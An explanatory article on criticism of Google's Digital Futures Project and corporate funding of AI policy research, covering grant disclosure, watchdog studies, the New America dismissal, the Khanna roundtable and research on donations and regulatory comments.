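# Criticism of Google's Digital Futures Project and of corporate funding of AI policy research

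## What Google funds and what it discloses

The Digital Futures Project, which Google launched on 11 September 2023, supports research, meetings and debate on how governments should deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Its grant money, the Digital Futures Fund, comes from Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm. The grants go to universities and to think tanks, which are usually non-profit organisations that research public policy and try to inform policymakers. By April 2026 Google.org had committed over $35 million. Watchdogs, journalists and researchers argue that such money shapes the debate on rules for the company that gives it. Google and its grantees answer that the research is independent and the funding disclosed. Ideally, disclosure covers the amount and terms of funding as well as its source. Google names many of its grantees but publishes very little about the amounts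 or terms.

Think tanks matter to a company like Google because legislators rely on them. Think tank staff advise Congress on pending bills, write questions for hearings, testify at them and sometimes help draft laws, according to *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a brief on think tank funding by the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Washington. Much of this happens out of public view. A firm that lobbies for a company must register and list the bills it worked on, but a think tank funded by the same company does not have to. For this reason, the political scientist Daniel Drezner, whom the brief cites, thinks that funding a think tank "can be as valuable as spending on lobbyists".

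A funder's influence depends partly on the kind of grant. A restricted grant pays for a stated project or topic, such as a report on AI and jobs, so the funder has some say in what is studied. The recipient of an unrestricted grant chooses how to spend it, but if the money pays for salaries, the recipient may be just as anxious to have the grant renewed. A Quincy Institute brief gives an extreme example of restricted funding. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), later one of Google's grantees, took $250,000 from the United Arab Emirates for a report on an arms-control arrangement that stood in the way of the country's drone imports. The think tank's chief executive sent the Emirati ambassador the proposal and asked whether it matched what he had in mind. The brief calls such cases rare.

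A funder with a stake in the answer creates a conflict of interest, because the researcher owes readers an honest finding while the funder benefits from some findings and is hurt by others. On its *Transparency* page, which sets out its political activity, Google backs "flexible policies that drive innovation while providing appropriate safeguards". A strict licensing regime for AI models would cost it money, and a public programme to spread AI through government offices would bring it customers. This does not show that any researcher changed a conclusion to suit Google. Research independence, meaning researchers' control over their questions, methods, conclusions and publication, can survive a conflict of interest. But a funder can also affect the debate without changing any conclusions, by choosing which people and questions to pay for. Because of this selection effect, the wording of Google's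 questions is worth examining closely.

### The grants and the questions

In *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI*, Gosselink (2023) announced a $20 million Google.org fund and named its first ten grantees. Four work mainly on foreign policy and security: CNAS, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Brookings and the Aspen Institute cover most areas of public policy. The list also includes an MIT research group on the future of work and SeedAI, a small AI policy non-profit. The grantees come from more than one political camp, and include both the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, and the Leadership Conference Education Fund, which belongs to a civil rights coalition.

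Two days after the launch, the US Senate held the first of its AI Insight Forums, closed meetings at which senators heard from industry and civil society. More than sixty-five senators came, according to *September 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Tolentino, 2023). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended, as did Maya Wiley, the head of the Leadership Conference, whose Education Fund Google had just named as a grantee. Google launched the project just as Congress began looking for expertise, but the dates alone do not show that it timed the launch for the forum or that a grant had anything to do with Wiley's invitation.

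Gosselink set the grantees questions on security, on work and the economy, and on governance. One of them is "how can governments use AI to boost productivity and economic growth?" A critic could fairly call this favourable to industry, because it assumes that governments should use AI and that growth will follow, and because a company that sells AI gains from every good answer. The security question begins more neutrally, with "How will AI impact global security". A paper concluding that AI makes war more likely would answer that as fully as one concluding that AI makes war less likely.

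The fund soon expanded beyond the United States. In *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe*, Google committed €5 million to European grantees, including the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Belgium and Progressives Zentrum in Germany. Six grantees in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America followed, and Google's *6 nonprofits shaping AI policy* lists a topic for each. For example, the Wilson Center was to study how AI could raise growth in Latin America and suggest policies for its adoption, and the Brazilian group VoteLGBT was to explain how AI could help identify and fight political violence against LGBT people. The assigned topics suggest that the grants are restricted, although Google has not described them that way.

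In April 2026 Google.org added $15 million. Johnson (2026), in *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*, set out three research themes for the new cohort:

- **Work and the economy**, which covers labour markets, changes in manufacturing and healthcare, and policies to widen opportunity for workers.
- **Innovation and infrastructure**, which covers the energy and facilities that AI needs and their contribution to national competitiveness.
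- **Security and governance**, which covers frameworks for responsible innovation and the use of AI to protect critical institutions.

The first theme includes "Exploring AI's impact on labor markets", which allows for negative findings. The second begins with "Understanding the infrastructure and energy demands required to power AI leadership", which assumes that AI leadership is the goal. A researcher who suspected that the country was building too many data centres could apply, but would have to challenge that assumption.

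Johnson named four recipients as "a few" of the new cohort: American Compass, CSIS (for the second time), the Urban Institute and CENIA, Chile's national AI centre. Two months later Google published its own agenda for US policy, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), with chapters on workforce preparedness, on energy and data centres, and on standards for the most advanced models. These chapters overlap closely with the research themes. Google may be paying for research in areas where it wants policy, or the overlap may only reflect that most people in AI policy were working on jobs, electricity and safety in 2026.

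### What an outsider can learn about a grant

In its project overview, *Supporting AI Innovation*, Google says it hopes the research will help to "shape global, pro-innovation frameworks". The overview's subpages cover governance, security and economic opportunity. Each has a summary by Google and a notice that the researchers' views are independent and that Google endorses no particular proposal.

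The lists of funded work give titles and dates but no amounts or terms. Eight of the twelve items in Google's *Strengthening Cybersecurity in an AI-Powered Future* come from R Street, so the range of organizations with published work is much narrower than the range of grantees. The list in Google's *Transforming Economies and Improving Lives Through AI* mixes papers from Brookings and CEPS with one from the Boston Consulting Group and one from Google's own research division, so a reader cannot tell from it who received a grant.

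Google also publishes a list of groups it supports, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, again without amounts. The list covers a different budget, the "most substantial contributions" of Google's US Government Affairs and Public Policy team, which presses the company's case to officials and legislators in Washington. A Google.org grant would not by itself put a think tank on the list, but the 2025 edition includes five of the fund's ten inaugural grantees (Aspen, Brookings, Carnegie, CSIS and R Street), as well as American Compass and the Urban Institute. At least seven organisations that Google has named as recipients of the fund therefore also receive money from the policy team. Without amounts, outsiders cannot tell which source of funding is larger.

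The list also changes over time. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a watchdog on large technology companies, compared archived versions and found that Google had removed 214 groups and added 101 in early 2025 (*Google's Disappearing DEI Groups*, 2025). TTP is run by the US non-profit Campaign for Accountability, which refused to name its own funders in 2016, Fortune (2016) reported, though the software company Oracle came forward as one. Of the groups Google removed, 58 worked on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and TTP interprets the change as a retreat under pressure from the Trump administration. TTP states that Google "sharply reduced its support" for such groups, but it had not established this, and it concedes a few lines later that it does not know whether Google stopped the funding or only stopped listing it. Google told CNBC that the groups it supports change each year according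 to where its money will do most good.

A group's removal from the list proves little. The National Network to End Domestic Violence was among the groups removed, but Google said it had given the network $75,000 in 2024, and the network is back on the 2025 edition. None of the removed groups that TTP names in its report is a known grantee of the Digital Futures Fund. However, TTP names only a handful of the 214 and describes one cluster of the others as tech policy groups, so some of the unnamed groups could be grantees. Five inaugural grantees (CNAS, IST, the Leadership Conference Education Fund, the MIT group and SeedAI) are missing from the 2025 edition, but they may never have been on the list, and Google.org could fund all five without listing any of them.

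The recipients' own disclosures are the other source of information. CNAS and CSIS both earn four stars out of five for transparency from the Quincy Institute, which gives a fifth star only to think tanks that publish exact amounts. Brookings reports donations in ranges and does not let corporations or their foundations remain anonymous. For July to December 2025, it lists Google.org among donors of $500,000 to $999,999, along with Amazon, the Ford Foundation and the Gates Foundation.

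The entry does not mention the Digital Futures Fund, or any project or purpose. The money could be a late instalment of the 2023 grant, a new grant from the 2026 round or support for something unrelated to AI. A reader of a Brookings paper on AI governance could learn from the donor list that Google.org is a large donor to the institution, but not whether Google.org paid for the paper.

Google's two funding announcements and its project pages do not give the sum awarded to any single grantee. They also do not include the grant agreements, which would show whether Google sees drafts, whether it can withhold payment and what a grantee must deliver. Nor do they explain how Google selects recipients, who makes the decision or which applicants it turned down. Some recipients of Google.org money disclose more. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, announced in *Georgetown's Center for Security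 and Emerging Technology Awarded $2M Google.org Funding* that it had received $2 million to make scientific research more accessible. CSET did not describe this as a Digital Futures grant, but the announcement suggests that accepting Google.org money does not in itself require a recipient to keep the amount secret.

### What the law requires

US law does not require the non-profits that receive this money to name their donors publicly. Their annual tax return, Form 990, is public and shows what share of revenue came from donations or investments. According to the Quincy Institute, 18 of the 50 leading US think tanks it studied disclosed no donors. Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks* later found 30 such organisations among 75 foreign policy think tanks. By that standard, Brookings and CSIS are among the more open institutions in Washington.

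Witnesses before House committees must file a "Truth in Testimony" form on possible conflicts of interest, although many ignore the requirement, and the Senate has no equivalent. The House rule, as Brookings quotes it at the head of its donor list, covers federal grants and contracts, and payments originating with a foreign government, so it does not cover a grant from an American company's philanthropic arm.

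The Quincy Institute wants Congress to go further and require every non-profit that seeks to influence public policy to name its corporate, US government and foreign government donors above $10,000. The Justice Department could fine those that did not. The institute also wants the Senate to adopt the House's forms and both chambers to enforce them. This would be a large change for think tanks that now disclose nothing, but a smaller one for the Digital Futures Fund. The law would need to settle whether Google.org counts as a corporate donor. Even if it did, non-profits would not have to say which project a payment funded or on what terms, so there would still be doubt about what the money bought, as there is at Brookings, which already names Google.org.

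The institute's public database, the Think Tank Funding Tracker, does not fill the gap either. It covers money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. It includes a few technology firms, such as IBM and Palantir, as contractors, but does not track the technology industry as a category. TTP runs a database that does, but it relies on the companies' own disclosures, so it has the same omissions as Google's list.

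### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI also pays for policy research. On 17 August 2026, it announced grants to 14 six-month projects in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The grants total $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 per project, and up to another $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. Chalfant (2026) noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum, including the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute.

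OpenAI disclosed more than Google about how it chose grant recipients. It ran a public call with written requirements (OpenAI, *Industrial Policy Grants*, 2026), reported receiving over 400 responses, and described all 14 winning projects, though it too left out the amount of each grant. However, OpenAI exerted more control over the research agenda. Applicants had to pick a proposal from a policy paper that OpenAI had published in April and say how they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge" it.

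One OpenAI-funded project, by the Abundance Institute, will study how US states can expand electricity supply to meet demand from data centres, which is close to what an AI company would want studied. Another, by IST, will work out how to detect and respond to AI systems that improve themselves without human control, a danger that OpenAI's own research could produce. IST was also among the first grantees of Google's fund, and CEPS, another of OpenAI's 14 grantees, was among the fund's first European recipients. The Urban Institute, which Google named in April, and the American Enterprise Institute are partners in a commission on AI and the workforce that OpenAI is now helping to fund.

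## The case that Google's money shapes policy research

The case against corporate research funding starts with how companies choose what to fund. A company facing regulation will tend to support people who already share its view of the issue, and questions whose answers cannot hurt it much. The researchers it supports can hire staff, publish more and get more invitations to testify, while others struggle for money or move to different subjects. Grantees who hope for another grant learn what annoys the funder and avoid it. Lawmakers then hear from experts the regulated company helped to choose, and the debate favors the company even if every expert is honest and every paper is sound.

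No watchdog appears to have published a detailed investigation of the Digital Futures Project. There is little direct criticism of it beyond a launch-day remark in The Verge Today's *Google cares about responsible AI too*, which compared the $20 million fund with the $21 billion profit that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had reported for the previous quarter. Watchdogs have mostly investigated other subjects. For example, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) tracks the more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political spending groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The critics' case against the fund therefore relies on how Google and its peers have used other money, and two of the three best-documented examples date from 2017.

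### Four routes of influence

Money could influence policy research by four routes, and each would leave different evidence. When a funder influences research by choosing which questions and people to support, no single paper looks suspicious, so an investigator has to compare many grants. It would help to know whom Google turned down and what the successful applicants had written before Google funded them. Without the names of the rejected applicants, outsiders can study only the researchers Google funded.

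Self-censorship by recipients who hope to have their grants renewed is harder to detect, because a paper that nobody writes leaves no record. Proof would have to come from an institution's emails, successive drafts or former staff. Failing that, a researcher could compare how a think tank treats Google with how it treats similar companies that don't fund it.

Withdrawal of support should be the easiest kind of influence to trace, because a critical publication would be followed by a complaint and then a smaller grant or none. But grants also end for many ordinary reasons, and a funder whose threat works never has to carry it out. Payments would therefore stay steady both where a threat succeeded and where nobody made one.

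Companies use funded experts as independent voices largely in public. Hearing records, letters to regulators and conference programmes show who spoke and whose work a company cited, and an investigator can match the names to known grants. A match shows that lawmakers lacked a relevant fact, but not that the expert would have spoken differently without the money or that the testimony persuaded anyone.

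### Counting Google-funded papers

In *Google Academics Inc* (July 2017), TTP, then called the Google Transparency Project, tried to measure Google's funding of academics. Its staff began with conference programmes and the CVs of authors with known ties to Google, then searched Google Scholar in three ways. They paired the names on Google's own lists of award winners with policy terms such as "antitrust" and "fair use", looked for papers that thanked Google for a grant or fellowship, and looked up other policy papers by authors they had already found. An analyst checked the results for relevance and for any acknowledgement of Google's support.

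The search produced 329 papers from 2005 to 2017. TTP called the funding direct if Google had supported an author, and indirect if it had supported only an institution or group that an author belonged to.

| Type of funding | Papers | No acknowledgement of Google | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 179 | 85 | 47% |
| Indirect | 150 | 131 | 87% |
| All | 329 | 216 | 66% |

TTP led with the 66%, but most of the undisclosed cases involve indirect funding, and some of those authors had received nothing from Google. It also stated that authors failed to disclose direct funding in 26% of cases, a figure it got by dividing the 85 papers by all 329. Among the 179 papers with direct funding, the rate is 47%, so TTP understated its most damaging result. But TTP also included later policy papers by people Google had once funded, so a paper could be among the 85 even if its author did not hide who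 paid for it.

The papers clustered at times when Google was under scrutiny. At least 50 antitrust papers by Google-funded authors appeared between 2011 and 2013. Output peaked in 2012, when European regulators and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were both investigating the company. Google may have been paying for a defence, but antitrust scholars also tend to write about whatever regulators are investigating. TTP did not count papers by unfunded authors for comparison. It says that the "overwhelming majority" of the papers tended to support Google's positions, but the method it describes does not include classifying papers by their conclusions.

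The correspondence that TTP obtained through open-records requests is more revealing than the counts. In July 2011 Google offered Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, a research grant for a paper on "search neutrality", the principle that a search engine should not favour its owner's products. Crane declined the money but wrote a paper against the principle anyway and sent Google a draft. Google then asked him to present it at conferences. Fortune (2017) quoted Crane as saying that corporate money "does get in the way of objective academic research". Crane reached his conclusion without the grant, so the money would have worked through a selection effect, by giving more resources to somebody who agreed with Google, rather than by buying the conclusion.

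Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, took a $40,000 grant from Google for research on copyright and innovation. Google called the grant unrestricted but made clear in its approval letter that it expected progress updates. Carrier disclosed the funding and said that two Google employees, including the one who oversaw the grant programme, had helped frame the study's interview questions. Outsiders cannot tell whether grants from the Digital Futures Fund carry similar expectations.

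The Tech Transparency Project's best evidence concerns experts whom Google funded but presented as independent. In 2011 Google's Eric Schmidt quoted David Balto, a former FTC official, in written answers to the Senate about whether Google was a monopoly, without mentioning that Google had paid for Balto's study. A year later, during the FTC investigation, Google's outside lawyer cited work by the Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge in a letter to the agency's chairman, again without disclosing Google's payments. The Tech Transparency Project also says that the European Commission commissioned academics from a Google-funded think tank to advise on whether regulation helps or hampers innovation, and later cited their work in a policy paper.

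Google called the study "highly misleading". In *Responding to the "Campaign for Accountability" report on academic research*, it objected that TTP had attributed to Google any work supported by any organisation it had ever belonged or donated to. Google said it requires grantees to disclose its funding and pays for discrete pieces of research, without trying to shape a scholar's later work. It also pointed to academics on the list who had opposed it on antitrust, net neutrality and privacy.

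Some of the academics were angrier. Bridy and Perzanowski (2017), in *Academics on Google's payroll?*, wrote that neither had ever received money from Google. Annemarie Bridy was on the list as an unpaid affiliate of a Stanford centre that Google supported. Aaron Perzanowski was on it because a co-author had worked at a law school clinic, and a court had directed settlement money from a class action against Google to that clinic. They argued that authors should disclose the funding behind a specific project, and that readers should then judge the results on their merits.

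The Tech Transparency Project (TTP) replied within days in its *Google Academics Inc. Update*. It removed Bridy's papers, corrected two entries for papers that had disclosed Google's support, and stopped listing one scholar as funded because the Google fellowship came three years after the paper. It told Perzanowski that the database named only the co-author as funded. It continued to count payments to universities, arguing that a company could otherwise avoid disclosure by paying scholars' universities instead of the scholars themselves. The current edition of *Google Academics Inc* (2017) lists 330 papers and a non-disclosure rate of 65%, so the corrections and additions hardly changed the totals.

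A payment to a law school is weak evidence that Google influenced one professor's paper, though TTP is right that institutional funding matters and readers may well want to know about it. TTP mixed such cases with ones like Balto's and Elhauge's, which made its criticism easy for Google to attack and drew attention away from the 85 papers that deserved it.

### New America and Open Markets

In August 2017 New America, a Washington think tank, dismissed Barry Lynn, who ran its Open Markets programme on monopolies and had criticised Google. Google and the family foundation of Schmidt, by then executive chairman of Alphabet, had given New America $21 million over the years, according to The Intercept (2017). That June, the European Union had fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Open Markets had published a 150-word statement applauding the fine.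 The New York Times reported that Schmidt complained to New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter. The Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America* recounts that the statement disappeared from the think tank's website and returned a few hours later without explanation. A couple of days later, Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave.

The two sides disagree about why. The most serious account comes from Sarah Miller, a member of Lynn's team, who said in Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) that Slaughter had told Lynn that Schmidt was ready to pull his funding from the entire institution. This is third-hand, and Google denied it, saying that Schmidt never threatened to cut off money and that its 2017 funding had not changed. In another statement, in Hackett (2017), *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust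 Crusader*, Google said that it respects the "independence, personnel decisions, and policy perspectives" of the groups it supports.

In *New America's Response to the New York Times*, Slaughter (2017) called the implication that Google had lobbied for the break "absolutely false". She said the break happened because Lynn had repeatedly breached standards of openness and collegiality. The Benton Institute's *New America Chair Says Google Didn't Prompt Critic's Ouster* reports that the think tank's co-chair, Jonathan Soros, told staff that neither Google nor Schmidt had tried to interfere with the research or threatened funding.

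Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objected that if the problem was Lynn's conduct, New America could have dismissed him and kept his team. Slaughter answered that she had wanted to make Open Markets independent, as New America had done with other programmes, so that Lynn could go on leading it.

The emails between them show how the think tank's leaders thought about Google's money, though they do not settle who was right about the dismissal. In 2016 Lynn organised a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren was to speak about the dangers of monopoly. Slaughter complained that Google had not had enough notice and asked Lynn for talking points to use with the company's chief lobbyist. She wrote that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and that Lynn should think "how you are imperiling funding for others". Lynn replied that the team did not normally warn companies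 about its events. But Lynn had discouraged Warren's original plan to give the speech at New America's own annual conference because it might cause discomfort higher up.

Other staff described similar caution. For *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*, Cohen (2018) interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees and obtained a recording of a staff meeting held after the dismissal. In the recording, Slaughter said that "basic courtesy" required giving donors a "heads-up" about very bad news. Franklin Foer, a fellow who had written a book attacking large technology companies, told Cohen that New America had insisted on a "balanced" panel at the book's launch. Foer later heard second-hand that the head of fundraising feared Google's reaction. New America replied that people at the meeting remembered it differently, and that it had paid for the writing of the book and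 promoted it heavily. Twenty-five current and former fellows wrote to the board with questions about Google's role, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Do-Not-Think Tank*.

Some evidence weighs against this case. New America's board hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, who interviewed nearly 40 people. He found that most employees trusted the organisation's intellectual independence and did not attribute Lynn's departure to funders. The board had an interest in hearing this, but Huggett also reported some harsh comments, including one founder's view that "Money, not mission, drives New America." The think tank later published the amount and purpose of each donation, but decided not to adopt a policy on whether staff should warn donors about unwelcome work.

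No document shows that Google cut New America's funding or threatened to, so this remains an allegation. The evidence of self-censorship is stronger. Slaughter rebuked Lynn over Google's money a year before the statement on the fine, and nothing in the emails suggests that Google had to threaten anyone first.

### The Khanna roundtable

In February 2024 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, held a closed meeting on AI with 22 academics. Khanna had told the Washington Post that the academics would "bring some objectivity" to a debate in which technology executives were telling Congress how to regulate them. *Ro Khanna's AI Academic Roundtable Stacked with Big Tech-Connected Scholars*, published by the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) that May, reported that 15 of the 22 (68%) had ties to large technology companies and that Khanna had not disclosed these ties. TTP obtained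 the guest list and looked for three kinds of connection: work for a company, research funding, and links to an organisation that had received money from a company or its executives.

TTP did not give separate totals for these. Sorting each person by the closest tie it reported gives the following.

| Closest tie | Participants | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, consulting or a visiting post | Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Deborah Raji (Google); Noah Feldman (Meta); Ayanna Howard (Microsoft) | 5 |
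| Research funding | Erik Brynjolfsson (Google and Schmidt's investment fund); Ifeoma Ajunwa (Microsoft); Ziad Obermeyer (Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropy) | 3 |
| Organisation only | Rediet Abebe, Markus Anderljung, Lawrence Lessig, Kristian Lum, Sarah Myers West, Rob Reich, Andrew Selbst | 7 |

Excluding ties that run only through an organisation lowers the total from 15 to 8, or 36% of the participants. Five people, or 23%, had worked for or advised a company, and several of those jobs were in the past. Howard's visiting post at Microsoft, for example, dates from 2016. Four people, or 18%, had worked with Google or had research funded by it. Lum's only tie at the time was to a conference that technology companies sponsor, but Lum announced a job at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, days after the meeting. Counting that job would raise the total of 8 to 9.

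The organisational ties vary a good deal. Reich held posts at a Stanford institute that Google and Microsoft support. Lessig had founded Creative Commons, which takes money from several technology companies, but he told TTP that he had stopped chairing its board in 2007. Anderljung was an adjunct fellow at CNAS, and TTP mentioned Google's funding of that think tank but did not mention the Digital Futures Fund. The oddest inclusion is Myers West, who helped lead the AI Now Institute. Google, DeepMind and Microsoft Research had helped pay for its launch, but AI Now later stopped taking such money and became a critic of the companies' influence on AI policy. TTP notes this in brackets but still counts Myers West among the 15. Without her the total is 14, or 64%.

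A high total is not surprising with a definition this wide. In 2021 the Tech Transparency Project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* counted at least 771 organisations that had received money from Google, Facebook or Amazon since 2015, based only on what the companies had chosen to disclose. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had joked about the 2017 study, "I don't know a single computer scientist who *isn't* funded by Google." A roundtable of AI experts chosen at random might well have had as many ties as Khanna's. TTP does not make that comparison, report what anyone said at the meeting, or suggest that a company picked the guests.

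The narrower complaint is more convincing. Khanna presented these academics as an alternative to industry, but at least two had ties that other attendees might have wanted to know about: Feldman's consulting firm counted Meta among its clients, and Ajunwa had received $690,000 from Microsoft. TTP acknowledged that many of the 15 were respected experts and that some had criticised the industry. If lawmakers get most of their advice from experts like these, critics have reason to worry about who funded the experts' careers, but one guest list cannot show that the money changed the advice.

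### Who pays for the watchdog

Google can respond to all of TTP's work by pointing out that TTP's parent body, Campaign for Accountability, has not practised the transparency it demands. Oracle, the only donor to come forward in 2016, was then in a lawsuit with Google over Google's use of the Java programming language. Oracle called itself "one of many" contributors in Roberts (2016), *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group*, and Microsoft said it was not among them. When Google raised the matter in 2017, Campaign for Accountability (2017) answered that Google "invariably points the finger at someone else" whenever its own bad behaviour comes to light.

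The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it does little to discredit the facts that TTP reports. Anyone can check whether Schmidt's answers to the Senate mention Google's payment to Balto, or whether Li worked for Google, and the answers don't depend on who paid for the research. Academics found mistakes in the 2017 database by checking individual entries, and TTP corrected several of them.

Oracle's money matters more to the choice of target and the breadth of the definitions. As a rival in the middle of a lawsuit with Google, Oracle had an obvious motive to fund a study of Google's academics and none to fund a study of its own. Google says that Oracle has itself paid for hundreds of articles, papers and events. TTP did not count those, though a count might have shown whether Google's conduct was normal for the industry or unusually bad. TTP's 2021 database added Facebook and Amazon, with Apple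 to follow, but did not include Oracle.

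## How Google and its grantees answer, and what studies of funding have found

Google's defence of the Digital Futures Fund starts with the independence of the people it supports, whom it calls "a range of independent thinkers". In its overview of the project, Google argues that questions about security, jobs and governance need "deep collaboration among industry, academia, governments and civil society". Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, says that getting AI policy right "will benefit everyone". If Walker is right, Google has little reason to bias the research, because good policy would benefit the company as well as the public.

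Critics dispute that premise. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI companies' goals and incentives do not always match the public's. The rest of the defence therefore has to hold even where Google's interests differ from the public's.

Part of the answer to the criticism is the grantees' political range, which has some value because think tanks of different leanings rely on different evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites research on the scientific papers used by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with each US party, which found that only 5% of those papers were cited by both sides. A company that funded only one side would be paying for a narrow part of the evidence. But a free-market think tank and a civil rights group can disagree about most things and still both avoid addressing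 the rules that would hurt Google most. The important difference is over how to regulate AI companies, and party leanings are a rough guide to that.

Companies also know things about AI that outsiders do not. Wei and colleagues accept that this makes some industry involvement in policy desirable, and note that universities often lack the computing power to study large models on their own. This is a good argument for giving researchers access to models, data and engineers, but a weaker one for grants, since a think tank can receive money from Google without learning anything about how its systems work. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed complained that AI companies exploit their advantage by withholding information about their models and training data.

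A final argument is that some work would not exist without this money. That is easy to believe of the Brazilian group VoteLGBT, whose Google-funded project on political violence has no obvious commercial value to the company. But Daniel Crane turned down Google's money in 2011 and wrote the paper anyway. The argument also supports the critics' point about a selection effect, because if some papers exist only because Google paid for them, its choice of grantees helps decide which papers exist.

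### What independence policies can block

Several academics defended their funding when the Tech Transparency Project asked about their ties to technology companies for its 2024 report on Ro Khanna's roundtable. Rob Reich pointed to the gift policy of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which Google and Microsoft support. Under the policy, HAI turns down gifts or gift terms that could threaten its "independence, accuracy, or autonomy" or limit what its researchers say. Markus Anderljung, an unpaid adjunct fellow at CNAS, quoted the think tank's policy. CNAS, one of the fund's first grantees, accepts contributions only if it "retains intellectual independence and full control over any content" they help fund.

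A policy like CNAS's, if the think tank enforces it, stops a funder from rewriting or burying a paper, which is the kind of interference most people would think of first. It does much less about the four routes by which critics say money shapes research. Google could still decline to renew a grant after an unwelcome paper, and a researcher who feared this could soften the paper while keeping full control of it. Control over content also does not oblige anyone to disclose the grant when a company cites the paper or a committee calls its author as a witness.

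Such a policy gives CNAS control over a grant's content only after Google has picked CNAS over other applicants and chosen which topics to fund. The think tank's 2016 grant from the United Arab Emirates shows how much the parties can settle before then. Its chief executive had checked the proposal with the ambassador, so CNAS could have had full control over the report and still have written the one its funder wanted.

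Ifeoma Ajunwa told TTP that Microsoft's money was an unrestricted gift that "does not come with any obligations to Microsoft whatsoever". Ajunwa also rejected the idea that academics should have no contact with the industry, arguing that they should use its resources for research that serves the public, including research on the legal and ethical problems its products raise. An unrestricted gift removes the company's say over the research question, but Microsoft still chose the recipient and could have chosen someone whose earlier work it liked more or less.

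Anderljung's main employer, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), goes further and takes no money from for-profit companies. Of these policies, only this one blocks selection by companies, because a company cannot favour an organisation that refuses its grants. GovAI still depends on philanthropies and individual donors, who also choose whom to support. Anderljung told TTP that GovAI's funders "have never exerted any influence" on its research agenda. They may well have never given instructions, but they would not need to if they already liked the agenda.

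Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, told TTP he is working on an organisation through which academics could certify that they do not take money that would undermine confidence in their research. This would extend GovAI's approach to individuals. A committee could check a certificate of independence more easily than a page of policy wording, at least if someone audits the claims. HAI, by contrast, judges for itself which gifts might compromise it.

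### When grantees disagree with Google

Grantees' publication records show that Google's money does not always buy agreement. Google can point to the critics on TTP's 2017 list of academics, and to Barry Lynn's team, which attacked the company's market power while working at a think tank it funded.

Examples of grantees criticising Google cannot show how often others hold back, and they can also mislead. A scholar may have formed a critical view years before the grant, or may criticise Google on a point that matters little to the company. Lynn's criticism seemed to show that grantees were independent until New America dismissed him. It would be strong evidence in Google's favour if a grantee used the fund's money to recommend something expensive for Google, such as strict liability for harm caused by AI models, and then received another grant. CSIS is an obvious place to look for such a case,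 because Google funded it in 2023 and again in 2026, though one renewal would show only that Google tolerated one paper.

### Donations and comments on federal rules

The most informative study of corporate giving and policy advice concerns US federal rulemaking rather than AI. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it usually gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment, and it must consider the comments before settling the final text. Regulators may trust a non-profit's comment more than a company's because the non-profit has no profits at stake. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied what happens to a non-profit's comments after a company gives it money.

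The study covered 892 large American companies that had commented on at least one rule between 2003 and 2016, and about 11,000 non-profits that had also commented and received a grant from a corporate foundation. Foundations list their grants in tax filings, so the researchers could match each grant to comments made in the same year and the next. The study omits gifts made directly by companies or their executives because there is no such record of them.

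A simple comparison would prove little. A drug company's foundation may favour health charities, and both the company and the charity will comment on health rules because health is their business. The researchers therefore also compared each company and non-profit with the same pair in other years. They measured the similarity of two comments with software that represents each text by its words, gives more weight to unusual ones, and calculates how close the two texts are.

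| Outcome | Change associated with a recent donation |
|---|---|
| Company and non-profit comment on the same rule, compared with the same pair in other years | 76% more likely |
| The same, also allowing for each organisation's activity that year | 46% more likely |
| Similarity of their comments, compared with other pairs | Up 4.7% of a standard deviation |
| Similarity of their comments, compared with the same pair at other times | Up 6.1% of a standard deviation |
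| Agreement in how negative their comments are | No detectable change |
| Similarity between the company's comment and the agency's discussion of the final rule, when a recent grantee also commented | Up 16% of a standard deviation |

The 76% rise starts from a very low base, since a given company and non-profit comment on the same rule in only 0.175% of cases. But the timing of the gifts suggests that shared interests alone don't explain the pattern. If they did, gifts made after a comment should predict commenting on the same rule about as well as gifts made before it. In the strictest model, a gift made shortly before a comment is linked to commenting on the same rule, but a gift made the year after is not.

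The changes in wording are much smaller. They amount to a slight shift of 6.1% of a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread. That estimate is also uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold, where a result this large would occur by chance up to one time in ten if donations made no difference.

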